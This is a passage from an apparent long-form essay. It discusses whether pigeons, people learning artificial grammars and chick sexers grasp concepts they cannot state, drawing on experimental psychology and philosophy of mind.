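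Two further experiments each tested four birds on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In one, the birds had to detect microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks and can be a sign of cancer. In the other, the birds had to tell malignant masses from benign ones, a task on which a panel of radiologists scored about 80%.

| Task | Accuracy on familiar pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
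| --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue, in color | 87% | 85% |
| Tissue, single hue | about 85% | about 70% |
| Microcalcifications | 83% | 69% |
| Masses | 71% | 50% |

The birds trained on the masses for 80 days, and each bird saw each of its 20 masses 480 times. Two birds reached about 80% accuracy and the other two about 60%. On new masses, all four were at chance on the first day and averaged 44% over the next four days. Levenson and colleagues conclude that the birds had memorized the training pictures, which is plausible because earlier work found that pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images. Training accuracy alone would have made the two better birds look about as good as the radiologists.

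The birds' accuracy on new tissue slides rules out memorization for that task, but it didn't test transfer, because the new slides came from the same medical center as the training slides and were all fairly clear examples. Compressing the images lowered accuracy from 94% on the single-hue slides to 79% with moderate compression and 73% with heavy compression, although the birds got back to 90% or more after training with feedback.

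The birds' consistent mistakes also suggest which cues they used. The benign slide they found hardest was crowded with cells, as cancers often are, and one of the difficult malignant slides had few cells and a lot of the pink tissue more typical of the benign slides. A learner would make these mistakes if it relied on a cue like crowding, which usually goes with cancer but doesn't make tissue cancerous. Ann's reliance on x in the two-cue example was similar.

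Levenson and colleagues also pooled the answers of the four single-hue birds by counting how many called each slide malignant. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random malignant slide gets more "malignant" votes than a random benign one, counting ties as half. The individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85, and the flock scored 0.99. Each bird had already trained on at least half of the 48 slides, so this wasn't a test on new cases. The flock's score is also roughly what pooling should produce, since four judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes would together score about 0.97.

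The flock's score is awkward for the performance view. If understanding a distinction just means drawing it reliably, the flock understands it better than any single pigeon does. A defender of the view could accept this. They could also reply that only individuals understand things, but then understanding requires more than reliability.

### Monet, Picasso and a simple classifier

Twenty years earlier, Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, had found something closer to transfer. As Vokey and Tangen describe the study in *Learning an Artist's Style*, the pigeons learned to tell ten Monets from ten Picassos. They could still do this when the researchers removed the color or blurred the pictures, but did worse when the paintings were upside down. They could also tell new Monets from new Picassos, and tended to treat Braque like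 Picasso and Cézanne like Monet.

These birds may not have needed the concepts of cubism and impressionism to sort the paintings. Vokey and Tangen fed random blocks of the paintings to a program that found recurring patterns in the pixels, and then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each pattern's strength by a weight and adds up the results. About eight patterns were enough to match the pigeons' results. The program also matched them with gray, blurred and inverted pictures, grouped Braque with Picasso and Cézanne with Monet, and put Delacroix, who belongs to neither school, somewhere in between.

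This doesn't prove that pigeons work the same way, but Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) also think that pigeons probably reduce complex picture categories to a few visual features. *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013) reports that even honeybees can learn to tell the two painters' works apart, with some success on paintings that are new to them.

Transfer to unseen painters is good evidence that a learner's rule is broad, but a broad rule can still be very simple. Vokey and Tangen suggest that human judgments of style, which seem to require sophistication, may also rest on fairly superficial features. If so, an art historian may recognize a Braque in much the same way as a pigeon does, and differ from the pigeon in what they can do after recognizing it.

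### What the parrot lacks

In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the philosopher Robert Brandom gives a well-known argument for locating the difference there. He imagines a parrot that makes the noise "That's red" exactly when a person would say it. The parrot and the person share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition. Such dispositions are common. Iron has one, because it rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

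The parrot, however, doesn't treat "red" as implying "colored", as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green". A person who says that something is red can use that claim as a reason for other claims, and can be asked for reasons for it. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, holds that a response applies a concept only if it has this kind of role in reasoning, and that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word.

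This demand differs from that of the reasons view, which requires learners to explain how they decide. Brandom allows that people can report what they see without inferring it from anything. In another of his examples, a chicken-sexer can have the concept of a male chick without knowing how he or she recognizes one. Brandom does require the chicken-sexer to know what follows from the claim that a chick is male, what would count as evidence for it and what it excludes.

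The pigeons seem to be in the parrot's position. A pathologist who calls a slide malignant can conclude that the growth may spread and that the patient probably needs treatment. For a pigeon, pecking the right button leads only to food. The first choice ends the trial, so the fact that a pigeon never chooses both buttons for one picture isn't evidence that it takes "malignant" to exclude "benign".

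In Sellars's story, John works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue ones until the shop installs electric lights, which make some blue ties look green to him. He learns to withhold judgment and say "it looks green" instead of "it's green". The pigeons faced a similar change when the compressed slides appeared, but unlike John, they had only two buttons and no way to withhold judgment, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have.

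### Recombining thoughts and noticing mistakes

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a requirement that need not involve words, called the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau quote it from his 1982 book in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for other objects b. For example, if you can think that this slide is malignant and that one is old, you must also be able to think that this one is old and that one is malignant. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that real thought only approximates.

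How much this constraint rules out depends on how strictly one reads it. Clapp and Duhau point out that one has to decide what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, and how many of the possible combinations a thinker must manage. If a thinker must manage all of them, even ordinary adults may fail, but if one is enough, the constraint excludes very little.

Honeybees have become the test case for the generality constraint. Peter Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, imagines a bee that can think that there is nectar 200 meters north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but can't think that there is nectar 200 meters north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell inside it, and they may have no way of combining the two. Carruthers takes this as a reason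 to reject the strict reading, which would probably deny concepts to most animals. He argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Clapp and Duhau reply that the bee violates even the strict version only if the thought about nectar north of the brood chamber is well formed in some system of representation that the bee has, and Carruthers gives no reason to think it is. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, holds that honeybees don't meet the constraint.

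The tissue experiments provide little evidence about whether pigeons meet Evans's constraint, because the birds had to make only one judgment about each picture. A more informative experiment would separately teach the birds to choose the larger of two pictures, then test whether they can pick out the larger of two malignant slides from a mixed set with little extra training. Success would suggest that the birds can use the distinction between benign and malignant tissue outside the task in which they learned it.

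Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, looks for another kind of evidence that doesn't depend on language. He argues that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it meets three conditions:

- It systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs.
- It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
- It can learn to do better as a result of detecting them.

Allen's reason is that an animal can notice it has misclassified something only if it can compare its response with a standard beyond how the thing looks at the moment. He offers the conditions as good evidence that an animal has a concept, not as a definition of having one. Donald Davidson also thought mistakes were central, but he drew the opposite conclusion about animals. He held that to believe anything one must grasp that beliefs can be false, and that this takes language.

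Levenson's pigeons clearly meet Allen's first condition. Their improvement from 50% to 85% accuracy doesn't show that they meet the other two, because they could tell they were wrong when no food came. When the researchers rewarded every answer, accuracy on new tissue slides stayed about the same, at 85% on the first day and an average of 83% over the next four. But this is only weak evidence that the pigeons fail those two conditions, because they couldn't change an answer and, with every answer rewarded, had no reason to want to.

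A fairer test would let the animal decline a difficult trial or take back a choice. Smith, Beran and colleagues, in *Animal Metacognition*, review experiments on whether animals, including pigeons, monitor their own uncertainty. They warn that simple associations could explain the behavior in some of these tests. An animal might avoid borderline pictures because they have seldom earned it food, without any sense that it might be wrong. The same doubt applies to Allen's second condition.

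### Concepts as abilities to discriminate

People who think the pigeons have a concept can reply that Brandom uses the wrong standard. An animal that classifies new cases correctly has picked out something general, and calling this a mere response because the animal can't talk seems to assume what he needs to show. Many psychologists who study animal learning use the term "perceptual concepts" in this sense and point out that similarity also guides how people use words.

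Infants make it look particularly implausible that having a concept requires language. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that people are born with some conceptual representations as well as sensory ones. If she is right, having a concept can't require mastering a word. But this doesn't show that discrimination is enough for having a concept, because Carey distinguishes conceptual representations from perceptual ones, and a pigeon that responds to texture may have only the perceptual kind.

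Philosophers who identify concepts with abilities also usually require more than sorting. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) gives the example that the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Someone who drops the inference requirement has to explain why Vokey and Tangen's classifier doesn't have the concept of cubism, since it learned from examples and generalized to painters it hadn't been trained on, just as the pigeons did.

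One could say that being able to classify is all it takes to have the concept. Margolis and Laurence think disputes of this kind are not only about what to call a "concept", because the parties disagree about how to explain thought. Here the disagreement also affects what we should expect of a learner, since someone who can only sort will be no help when the task changes to, say, explaining why two slides differ. Brandom's demand seems too strong if it requires words. A weaker demand is that the ability should connect with other things the creature knows or can do. Infants and animals could meet this demand, but it still requires more than accuracy on new cases.

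### A person with a pigeon's training

Suppose Clara goes through the pigeons' training, with coins instead of pellets, and gets 85% of new slides right. Nobody has told her what the pictures show. Unlike the parrot, she can put her answers into words and reason with them. She can infer from "this is a blue one" that the slide isn't a yellow one and that pressing blue will earn a coin. But she could draw the same inferences if the pictures were Monets and Picassos, because the inferences don't depend on what the blue slides have in common.

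Now someone tells her that blue means malignant. She can immediately infer that the patient may need treatment, because the word connects her answers to what she already knew about cancer. But she is no better at reading the slides, and she still doesn't know what in the picture supports her answer, so she couldn't mention crowded cells if a colleague disagreed. Brandom's account requires her to connect an answer both to what follows from it and to what supports it, and a familiar word supplies mainly the first connection. When a model's concept has no name, the learner doesn't get that connection either.

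Clara's skill may also be isolated from the rest of her thinking. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that concepts must recombine freely, and that minds made entirely of specialized modules couldn't do this. The argument is about the design of whole minds, but a newly trained skill could be similarly isolated in someone whose other concepts combine without difficulty. An experimenter could test this by asking Clara which of two blue slides is the clearer example, or what would have to change for one of them to become yellow.

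Allen's conditions suggest another test, which doesn't require Clara to describe the slides. She labels 60 new slides, gets 51 right, and then looks through them again without feedback, reversing any answers she now thinks are wrong. Suppose she reverses ten, of which seven were mistakes. She now has 55 right, or 92%. If she had picked the ten at random, she would on average have corrected only one or two mistakes and made eight or nine correct answers wrong, which would have lowered her score to about 73%. Such an improvement would be some evidence that she has a standard for checking her answers, even if she can't say what was wrong with the ones she changed.

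## Artificial grammars: what learners know but do not say

The fictional Clara could improve her answers without being able to say what had been wrong with them. Psychologists have studied real people in much the same position since 1967, when Arthur Reber published *Implicit learning of artificial grammars*. His participants learned to tell letter strings that followed certain rules from strings that broke them, but they couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously. Critics have argued ever since that the participants knew something much simpler than the rules, and could have shown this if asked the right questions.

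### Forty-one strings

A finite-state grammar is a set of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. To make a string, you begin at the starting point and follow the arrows, writing down their letters, until you reach a point where you may stop. Reber and Allen used the following grammar in 1978, and several researchers in the later debate adopted it.

| At this point | You may |
| --- | --- |
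| Start | write M and go to A, or write V and go to B |
| A | write T and stay at A, or write V and go to C |
| B | write X and go to D |
| C | stop, write T and stop, or write R and go to B |
| D | stop, write M and stop, write T and go to A, write V and go to C, or write R and go to E |
| E | stop, write R and stay at E, or write M and stop |

VXM is grammatical, because V leads to B, X leads to D, and M ends the string. MTTVRX is also grammatical, and goes through A three times, then C, B and D. VXRT is ungrammatical, because R leads to E, where T is not an option. The letters that may come next depend only on the current point, so the same letter can be followed by different letters in different places. For example, X can follow V at the start of a string, but not after MV. The grammar allows 41 strings of three to six letters.

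In Reber's 1967 study, people memorized grammatical strings of letters without knowing that there were any rules. The more strings they had worked on, the easier they found it to memorize new ones from the same grammar. Reber then told them that a complex set of rules governed the order of the letters, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to judge new strings. They did well above chance. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, put the typical score in such experiments at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Allen and Reber found that people still judged strings better than chance two years after studying examples for 10 to 15 minutes.

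A score of 65% takes very little knowledge. The test list for this grammar has 25 grammatical and 25 ungrammatical strings. Eight of the ungrammatical strings begin with R, T or X, and no grammatical string does. Someone who rejected those eight and accepted everything else would get 33 of the 50 right, or 66%. Five of the grammatical test strings also appear among the 20 study strings, so a participant who remembered those five and guessed the rest would average 55%.

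The participants can't have relied on the first letter alone, because they rejected about half of the strings and that rule rejects only eight. But someone who scores 65% has not mastered this grammar, so these experiments don't show that people can master a concept without being able to state it. The question is whether the participants could have stated the part they knew.

### Marking the part that decides it

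Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, asked people for their reasons at each string instead of at the end. Fifty undergraduates studied grammatical strings and then judged the test list. They underlined the part that made a string right if they accepted it, and crossed out the part that made it wrong if they rejected it.

Dulany and colleagues then calculated each marked feature's validity, meaning how often relying on it would give the right judgment across the whole list. The pair RT occurs in four test strings, all ungrammatical, so crossing it out as a reason to reject a string has a validity of 100%. Seven test strings begin with VXR, but only four of those are grammatical, so accepting a string because it begins with VXR has a validity of 57%. If the marks show what people based their judgments on, a person whose marks have an average validity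 of 63% should classify about 63% of the strings correctly. The results roughly fit this prediction. When the researchers plotted each person's accuracy against the average validity of their marks, the best-fitting line did not differ significantly from perfect agreement, which has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

On this account, each person had put together their own set of conscious rules, most of them narrow and many of them sometimes wrong, and nobody had learned the grammar itself, even unconsciously. Dulany and colleagues called these sets of rules "correlated grammars" because they overlap with the real grammar enough to beat chance.

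People's mistakes support the idea that they had wrong rules as well as right ones. Participants saw every test string twice. If they had simply guessed whenever they didn't know whether a string was grammatical, they would have been wrong both times as often as wrong then right, or right then wrong, since each pattern has a probability of one quarter under guessing. But they misjudged 21% of the strings both times, while the two mixed patterns averaged 16% each. Some of their errors were therefore stable, as we would expect from people following a mistaken rule.

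Reber, Allen and Regan objected in 1985, and part of the dispute was over whether the marks were justifications people had made up for judgments they had reached unconsciously. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) answered with computer simulations in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*. If people had guessed at a justification each time, the match between marks and accuracy would turn up about once in 10 billion attempts.

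This answer rules out random guessing, but a person might instead have an unspoken sense that some letter combinations look odd. That sense could lead them both to reject MVRTR and to cross out its T, so the marks would match the judgments without a conscious rule behind either.

A mark also leaves the person's rule unclear. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) pointed out in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* that someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it can't be the fourth letter, or that it can't follow R. These rules lead to different judgments about other strings. Marking is more informative than sorting, but much less informative than stating an explicit rule.

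### Fourteen pairs of letters

Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that the private rules were mostly about pairs of neighboring letters. Five letters make 25 possible pairs, and the grammar uses 14 of them. Someone who knew those 14 pairs and that strings begin with M or V would judge 49 of the 50 test strings correctly. The exception is VRRRM, which contains only permitted pairs but has VR where the grammar doesn't allow it.

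In their first experiment, 59 students studied the usual 20 strings for ten minutes. Another 30 instead studied a list of 51 letter pairs, which appeared in about the same proportions as in the strings. These students never saw a whole string, so they had no chance to absorb the structure of the grammar. On strings with a permitted first letter, they scored 61.0%, which was not significantly different from the 59.3% scored by the students who had studied whole strings.

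So pairs are enough to produce the usual score, but the people who studied whole strings may not have been using them. Perruchet and Pacteau had told the pairs group that half of the test strings consisted entirely of pairs from its list. The other group had to find out for themselves what to look for, and they could have reached the same score in another way.

The second experiment tested this more directly by including ungrammatical strings that the pair rule can't detect. Of 72 test strings, 24 were grammatical, 24 contained a forbidden pair, and 24 contained only permitted pairs with one in the wrong place, such as MVX. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings people rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing would give zero. Scores were about 20 points for forbidden pairs and 7 for misplaced ones. People who had studied random strings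 scored around zero on both.

The drop from 20 points to 7 is good evidence that people mainly relied on pairs. Ann's rule in the two-cue example from the first section failed in the same way once the cues stopped matching. But 7 points is still significantly above zero, the score of someone who knew only the pairs. Most of people's extra knowledge seemed to concern the first pair in a string.

A third experiment tested whether people were aware of the pairs they knew. After studying whole strings, 58 students rated each of the 25 possible pairs on a six-point scale, from certain that it had not appeared to certain that it had. Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated a judge who rejects any string containing a pair that the student didn't recognize. On the original test list, excluding strings with a forbidden first letter, the simulated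 judges scored 18.9 points and the real participants scored 17.2.

That match looks impressive, though the researchers adjusted the cut-off for "recognized" so that some of the simulated judges would reject a realistic number of strings. They also conceded that people may recognize a pair just because it feels familiar, without recalling where they saw it. Such a feeling is hardly the kind of reason the reasons view requires.

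Reber had another argument that the knowledge was abstract. In a 1977 experiment with Lewis, people who had studied some of a grammar's strings had to unscramble others. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions correlated with those in the full set of strings that the grammar can produce (0.72) but not with those in the strings they had studied (0.04). This seemed to show that people had learned the grammar itself. Perruchet and Pacteau found another explanation. The scrambled strings came from the part of the set that people hadn't studied, so they were rich in the letters that the study strings lacked. Anyone rearranging those letters would tend to produce the pairs that were more common in the full set than in the study strings. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau later trained people on letter pairs alone and still got a pattern that Reber had taken as a sign of abstract knowledge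 (*A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, 1992).

### The same rules in new letters

If people know only that pairs such as MT and VX are permitted, their knowledge should be useless when the letters change. In 1969 Reber had people memorize strings, then changed the letters but kept the grammar. The earlier practice still helped them memorize the new strings. This transfer is the best evidence that learners acquired something more general than a list of pairs.

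Later experiments confirmed the effect for judging strings as well as for memorizing them. In their review *Implicit learning*, Dienes and Berry (1997) describe transfer from letters to music and from graphic symbols to nonsense syllables. They also cite a result that is hard to explain by knowledge of pairs alone. Gomez and Schvaneveldt found that people trained on whole strings could judge strings in a new set of symbols, whereas people trained on pairs could not.

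People might be able to do this without having learned the rules. Suppose the new letters are B, K, L, F and D in place of M, T, V, R and X, so that MTTTV becomes BKKKL. The strings share no letters, but both have a run of three identical letters in the middle and a different letter at each end. A person who remembers MTTTV can see the resemblance during the test. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, similarly argued that people may consciously work out the correspondence when they meet the new letters. If so, success with new letters shows some intelligence during the test, but it doesn't show that people had already learned anything abstract.

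Transfer also tends to be incomplete. Nearly all the studies that Dienes and Berry review found that people did worse in the new symbols than in the old ones. In one experiment with tones and lights, where the researchers told people which tone went with which light, people scored 58% on the familiar kind of sequence and 54% on the other. A person who understood the grammar and knew how the symbols corresponded should do as well in the new symbols as in the old ones.

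### Instructions for an unseen partner

The weakest part of the early experiments was asking people to state the rules, because nobody measured how good their statements were. Mathews and colleagues fixed this in *Role of implicit and explicit processes in learning from examples* (1989). Their learners judged strings for several hundred trials, with feedback. After every ten trials, they stopped to record complete instructions for a partner they would never see. The partner, who had no training, then did the same task using a transcript.

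The partners' results therefore measure how much of the learners' skill can be put into words. By the third week, with the letters unchanged, the learners averaged 2.45 violations on new strings, their partners 4.32 and a control group 9.14. (Fewer violations means better performance.) Taking the control group as the baseline, we can work out what share of the learners' advantage the words carried:

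- Learners' advantage over controls: 9.14 − 2.45 = 6.69
- Partners' advantage over controls: 9.14 − 4.32 = 4.82
- Share carried by the instructions: 4.82 ÷ 6.69 = 0.72

So the learners passed on about 72% of their gains to their partners through words alone. The partners never caught up, but they improved from block to block as the learners did, which suggests that the learners were putting new discoveries into words as they made them.

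Dienes and colleagues saw two problems with using partners. If a transcript contains example strings, the partner can learn from them as the original learner did, so the instructions will look better than they are. Partners also make mistakes in applying instructions, which makes the instructions look worse. The second problem can be serious. In another study, people given a rule that would have let them control a simulated system almost perfectly still managed only 60%.

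Dienes and colleagues avoided both problems by not using a partner. Half of the 40 people in their first experiment studied only grammatical strings, judged the test list twice and then described the rules and strategies they had used. The researchers applied the stated rules exactly to each test string, counting a string as half right if none of the rules covered it. This measures rule fidelity directly, as the first section defines it, except that it compares the rules with the grammar instead of with a model. The rules scored 55%, and the people who had stated them scored 65%. In a second experiment with 60 people, the rules scored 54% and the people again scored 65%.

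The calculation used for Mathews's partners can be repeated here with chance as the baseline. The stated rules accounted for 5 of the learners' 15 points above chance in the first experiment (about a third) and 4 of 15 in the second (about a quarter), much less than the 72% in Mathews's study. Some of the difference may come from partners filling gaps in the instructions with common sense, which no exact procedure can do. But Mathews's learners also had weeks of practice with feedback and many chances to put their knowledge into words, while the learners here studied the strings for about ten minutes and gave a single description at the end. Neither result is a safe estimate of the share of human skill that people can express.

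Mathews and colleagues also changed the letters and found, as in the other studies, that people did better than chance but worse than with the letters they had learned. Changing the letters should make spoken instructions even less effective, because "Accept anything that starts with VX" is no help with a new alphabet unless the learner also explains what role V and X play.

Another of their experiments used a grammar with a rule that fits in one sentence. Each string had eight letters. The first four could be any mixture of T, P and V, and the last four had to match them in order, with X for T, C for P and S for V. TPPVXCCS is therefore valid. Someone who knows the rule can judge every string correctly, but knowing only which letters tend to be neighbors helps little, because each letter in the second half depends on the one four places earlier.

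Some people did a passive task, in which they held a string in memory for a few seconds and then picked it out from several. Others underlined the letters they thought were wrong in faulty strings and then saw the correct string. With an ordinary finite-state grammar, the two groups later judged strings equally well. With the matching rule, people who had done only the passive task were close to chance, and those who had looked for mistakes did better. People who did the passive task first and then looked for mistakes did best.

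This is a useful clue to what people absorb without trying. They pick up which items go together locally, and that is enough to make progress with a grammar like Reber's. They don't seem to pick up a simple rule that connects distant positions unless they look for one. (Psychologists draw a related distinction between rule-based categories, which have a short verbal rule, and information-integration categories, which don't.)

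### Knowing without knowing that you know

By the 1990s the two sides disagreed about what would show that knowledge is unconscious. Reber relied on people's failure to describe the rules. Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that this standard was much too easy to meet, and proposed two conditions for a test of awareness. Its questions must be about the knowledge that is actually responsible for the person's performance (the information criterion), and it must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion).

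Asking learners to state the grammar can miss what they know for two reasons. If they have been relying on letter pairs, the question is about something they never used. An open request to describe one's strategy is also an insensitive test, because people leave things out. Dienes and colleagues count up to 21 associations that might be worth remembering in a six-letter string, including single letters and links between any two letters, so a learner may be slightly sure of dozens of associations across the strings but mention only three.

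Dienes and colleagues therefore also gave their participants a more sensitive test. They showed people 32 beginnings of strings, from zero to five letters long, and asked whether each of the grammar's five letters could come next. The researchers used each person's answers, and their confidence in them, to predict how well that person would judge whole strings. The average prediction was 63% correct, and the actual average was 65%. People whose stated rules gave only 55% accuracy could show nearly everything they knew when the questions were specific enough.

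Shanks and St. John applied these criteria to the evidence and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. Dienes and Berry agree that there is no convincing case of people who know the grammar yet perform at chance when asked the right direct questions. But they think this is the wrong test, because a person can answer "could R come next?" correctly while believing that the answer is a guess. Most people would ordinarily call that unconscious knowledge.

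Researchers can use two criteria to test whether people have knowledge they aren't aware of. Under the guessing criterion, the researcher looks only at answers that people say were pure guesses. If those answers are right more often than chance, people know something they don't realize they know. Under the zero-correlation criterion, the researcher compares people's confidence with their accuracy. If people are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they can't tell their knowledge from their guesses.

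Learners of artificial grammars meet the guessing criterion in some experiments. Dienes and Berry report that people were well above chance on strings where they believed they were guessing, and that about a third of all responses appeared to rest on purely implicit knowledge by this standard. The evidence on confidence is less consistent. Chan found a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.20 for people who had memorized strings of symbols, and 0.54 for people who had searched for rules. Both groups were equally accurate, but the searchers had a better idea of when they were right. Other researchers, however, have found that people who only memorize are also reliably more confident when they are right.

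Two findings suggest that these criteria pick out a real difference, not just people's modesty about what they know. When people had to call out random numbers while judging strings, their accuracy fell on the answers they had some confidence in, but not on the ones they thought were guesses. Patients with amnesia judged new strings about as well as healthy people (63% against 67%), but were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied (62% against 72%). This suggests the patients could judge new strings without remembering the studied ones very well.

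The guessing criterion has a statistical weakness because people's reports of their confidence are noisy. Someone with a faint but conscious idea will sometimes press "guess". When a researcher later selects all the "guesses", these answers will raise the score above chance even if nobody has any unconscious knowledge. *Regressive Research* (Shanks, 2017) makes a closely related objection to studies that select the participants who seemed least aware. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks had already shown in 2016 that experiments also commonly miss awareness because they are too small to detect it. They pooled the awareness tests from many experiments on visual search. Most had found no significant awareness, but together the tests showed that people did have some.

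Researchers still disagree about whether the knowledge that learners don't volunteer should be called "unconscious", though both sides can accept that such knowledge exists. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* (Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes, 2012) reports unconscious knowledge of more complicated grammars, in which one structure can sit inside another as clauses do in a sentence. A retrospective chapter in *Implicit Learning* by Paul Reber (not Arthur Reber), Batterink and colleagues, written 50 years after the first study, still describes learners who become sensitive to structure seemingly without being aware of it.

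A learner may be unaware of whether an answer is right or of what it is based on, and it helps to keep these apart in a teaching experiment. Dienes and Berry point out that native speakers are often very sure that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't say why. Clara could be just as sure about her slides and just as unable to give reasons. She would then pass any test based on confidence, so a researcher who wants to know whether she understands the concept has to ask about her reasons as well.

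### Reasons that made no difference

The worry so far has been that people know more than they say, but they can also give false explanations of their own behavior. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people confidently gave wrong reasons for what they had done.

In the best-known study, passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

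In another experiment, people memorized a list of word pairs, which for some of them included "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent, those people were more likely to say "Tide". When asked why, they tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their choices. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining someone else's behavior. One piece of evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment often guess the same reasons that the participants gave. The participants could therefore have arrived at those reasons without introspection.

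Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that whether a report can be trusted depends on how and when the researcher asks for it. In their account, people can accurately report what they are attending to or have just attended to, so their reports are reliable when they think aloud during a task or report immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when the researcher waits, or asks a general question about why people did something, because people then have to infer an answer. The shoppers had presumably never had the thought "this one is on the right", so they could not report it.

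The two positions are closer than they appear, because Ericsson and Simon allow that some processes, such as recognition, leave no reportable trace. When you recognize a friend, you are aware of the result but not of the steps. Many judgments about letter strings are probably similar, as are Clara's judgments about slides. For these judgments, better timing won't produce a good report, because the steps were never available to the person.

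Ericsson and Simon's advice about timing also bears on the grammar experiments. Dulany and colleagues asked for a mark at each judgment, which is close to this advice, and in their reply to Reber they defended this as the most valid moment to ask. Dienes and colleagues asked for rules only after 100 judgments, when people could easily leave something out. This difference in timing may help explain why the marks accounted for people's accuracy and the later descriptions did not.

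### Checking a rule by its mistakes

When a learner classifies 65% of strings correctly but states no usable rule, more specific questions may still reveal what the learner knows. If those questions also fail, the case for implicit knowledge is stronger, but it still depends on having asked about the right features. This is especially hard to ensure when the concept comes from a trained model, because the features a learner could be using may be unknown.

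Even a good rule doesn't show that the learner's own answers came from it. If a partner can follow the rule and score well, it contains real information about the concept and can be written down, checked and taught. That makes it valuable however the learner reached those answers. But the learner may have classified on some other basis, just as the shoppers gave sensible reasons for choosing stockings that had not determined their choices.

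To find out whether a learner uses a stated rule, it helps to test them on strings that the rule gets wrong. Suppose someone says that a string is good if it starts with M or V and contains only the 14 permitted pairs. This rule and the grammar give nearly the same answers on the usual test, but the rule accepts VRX and MVX, which the grammar rejects. Someone who confidently accepts both strings is probably using the rule, while someone who keeps rejecting them knows something that the rule leaves out.

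The students in Perruchet and Pacteau's study rejected strings with misplaced pairs only slightly more often than grammatical ones, so the pair rule describes most, but not all, of how they judged the strings.

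## Short written rules for a visual skill: sexing chicks and reading sex from retinas

One way to test a stated rule is to give it to people who have never done the task, as Mathews and colleagues did when they passed learners' instructions to untrained partners. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried this with chick sexing, philosophers' usual example of a skill whose practitioners can't give reasons for their judgments.

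Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, because males eat but don't lay. A sexer gently squeezes the chick to expose the inside of its vent and looks for about half a second at the bead, a pinhead-sized bump. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professionals who had done this full-time for an average of 24 years. The sexers put their best accuracy at 99.4% and their top speed at 960 birds an hour. These figures are credible because hatcheries kept careful records and paid sexers by the number of birds they sorted correctly.

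### A minute of instruction

For almost two decades, Biederman had occasionally tried and failed to find the difference between the sexes in a published set of 18 pictures, nine of each sex. So he and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the relevant part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that male beads bulged outwards, while female beads were flat or curved inwards.

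They turned this into a one-page instruction sheet. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, then look at the swelling between the ends of the lobes or just above them. A round swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male. A fairly flat swelling, or one pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female. Readers were also told that males are usually larger.

Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing judged the 18 pictures. About half then spent a minute reading the sheet and judged the pictures again in a different order. Nobody received feedback.

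| Group | Accuracy on the 18 pictures | Accuracy weighted by how common each type is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

People who judged the pictures twice without seeing the sheet went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look doesn't explain the improvement.

The novices' lead over the professionals means less than it seems. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen pictures of chick genitals before. With a live bird, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. In one picture, the camera angle made a concave female bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar had also found their rule by studying the same 18 pictures, so there were no held-out cases. The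 weighted figures don't fix this, since they only count some of those pictures more heavily.

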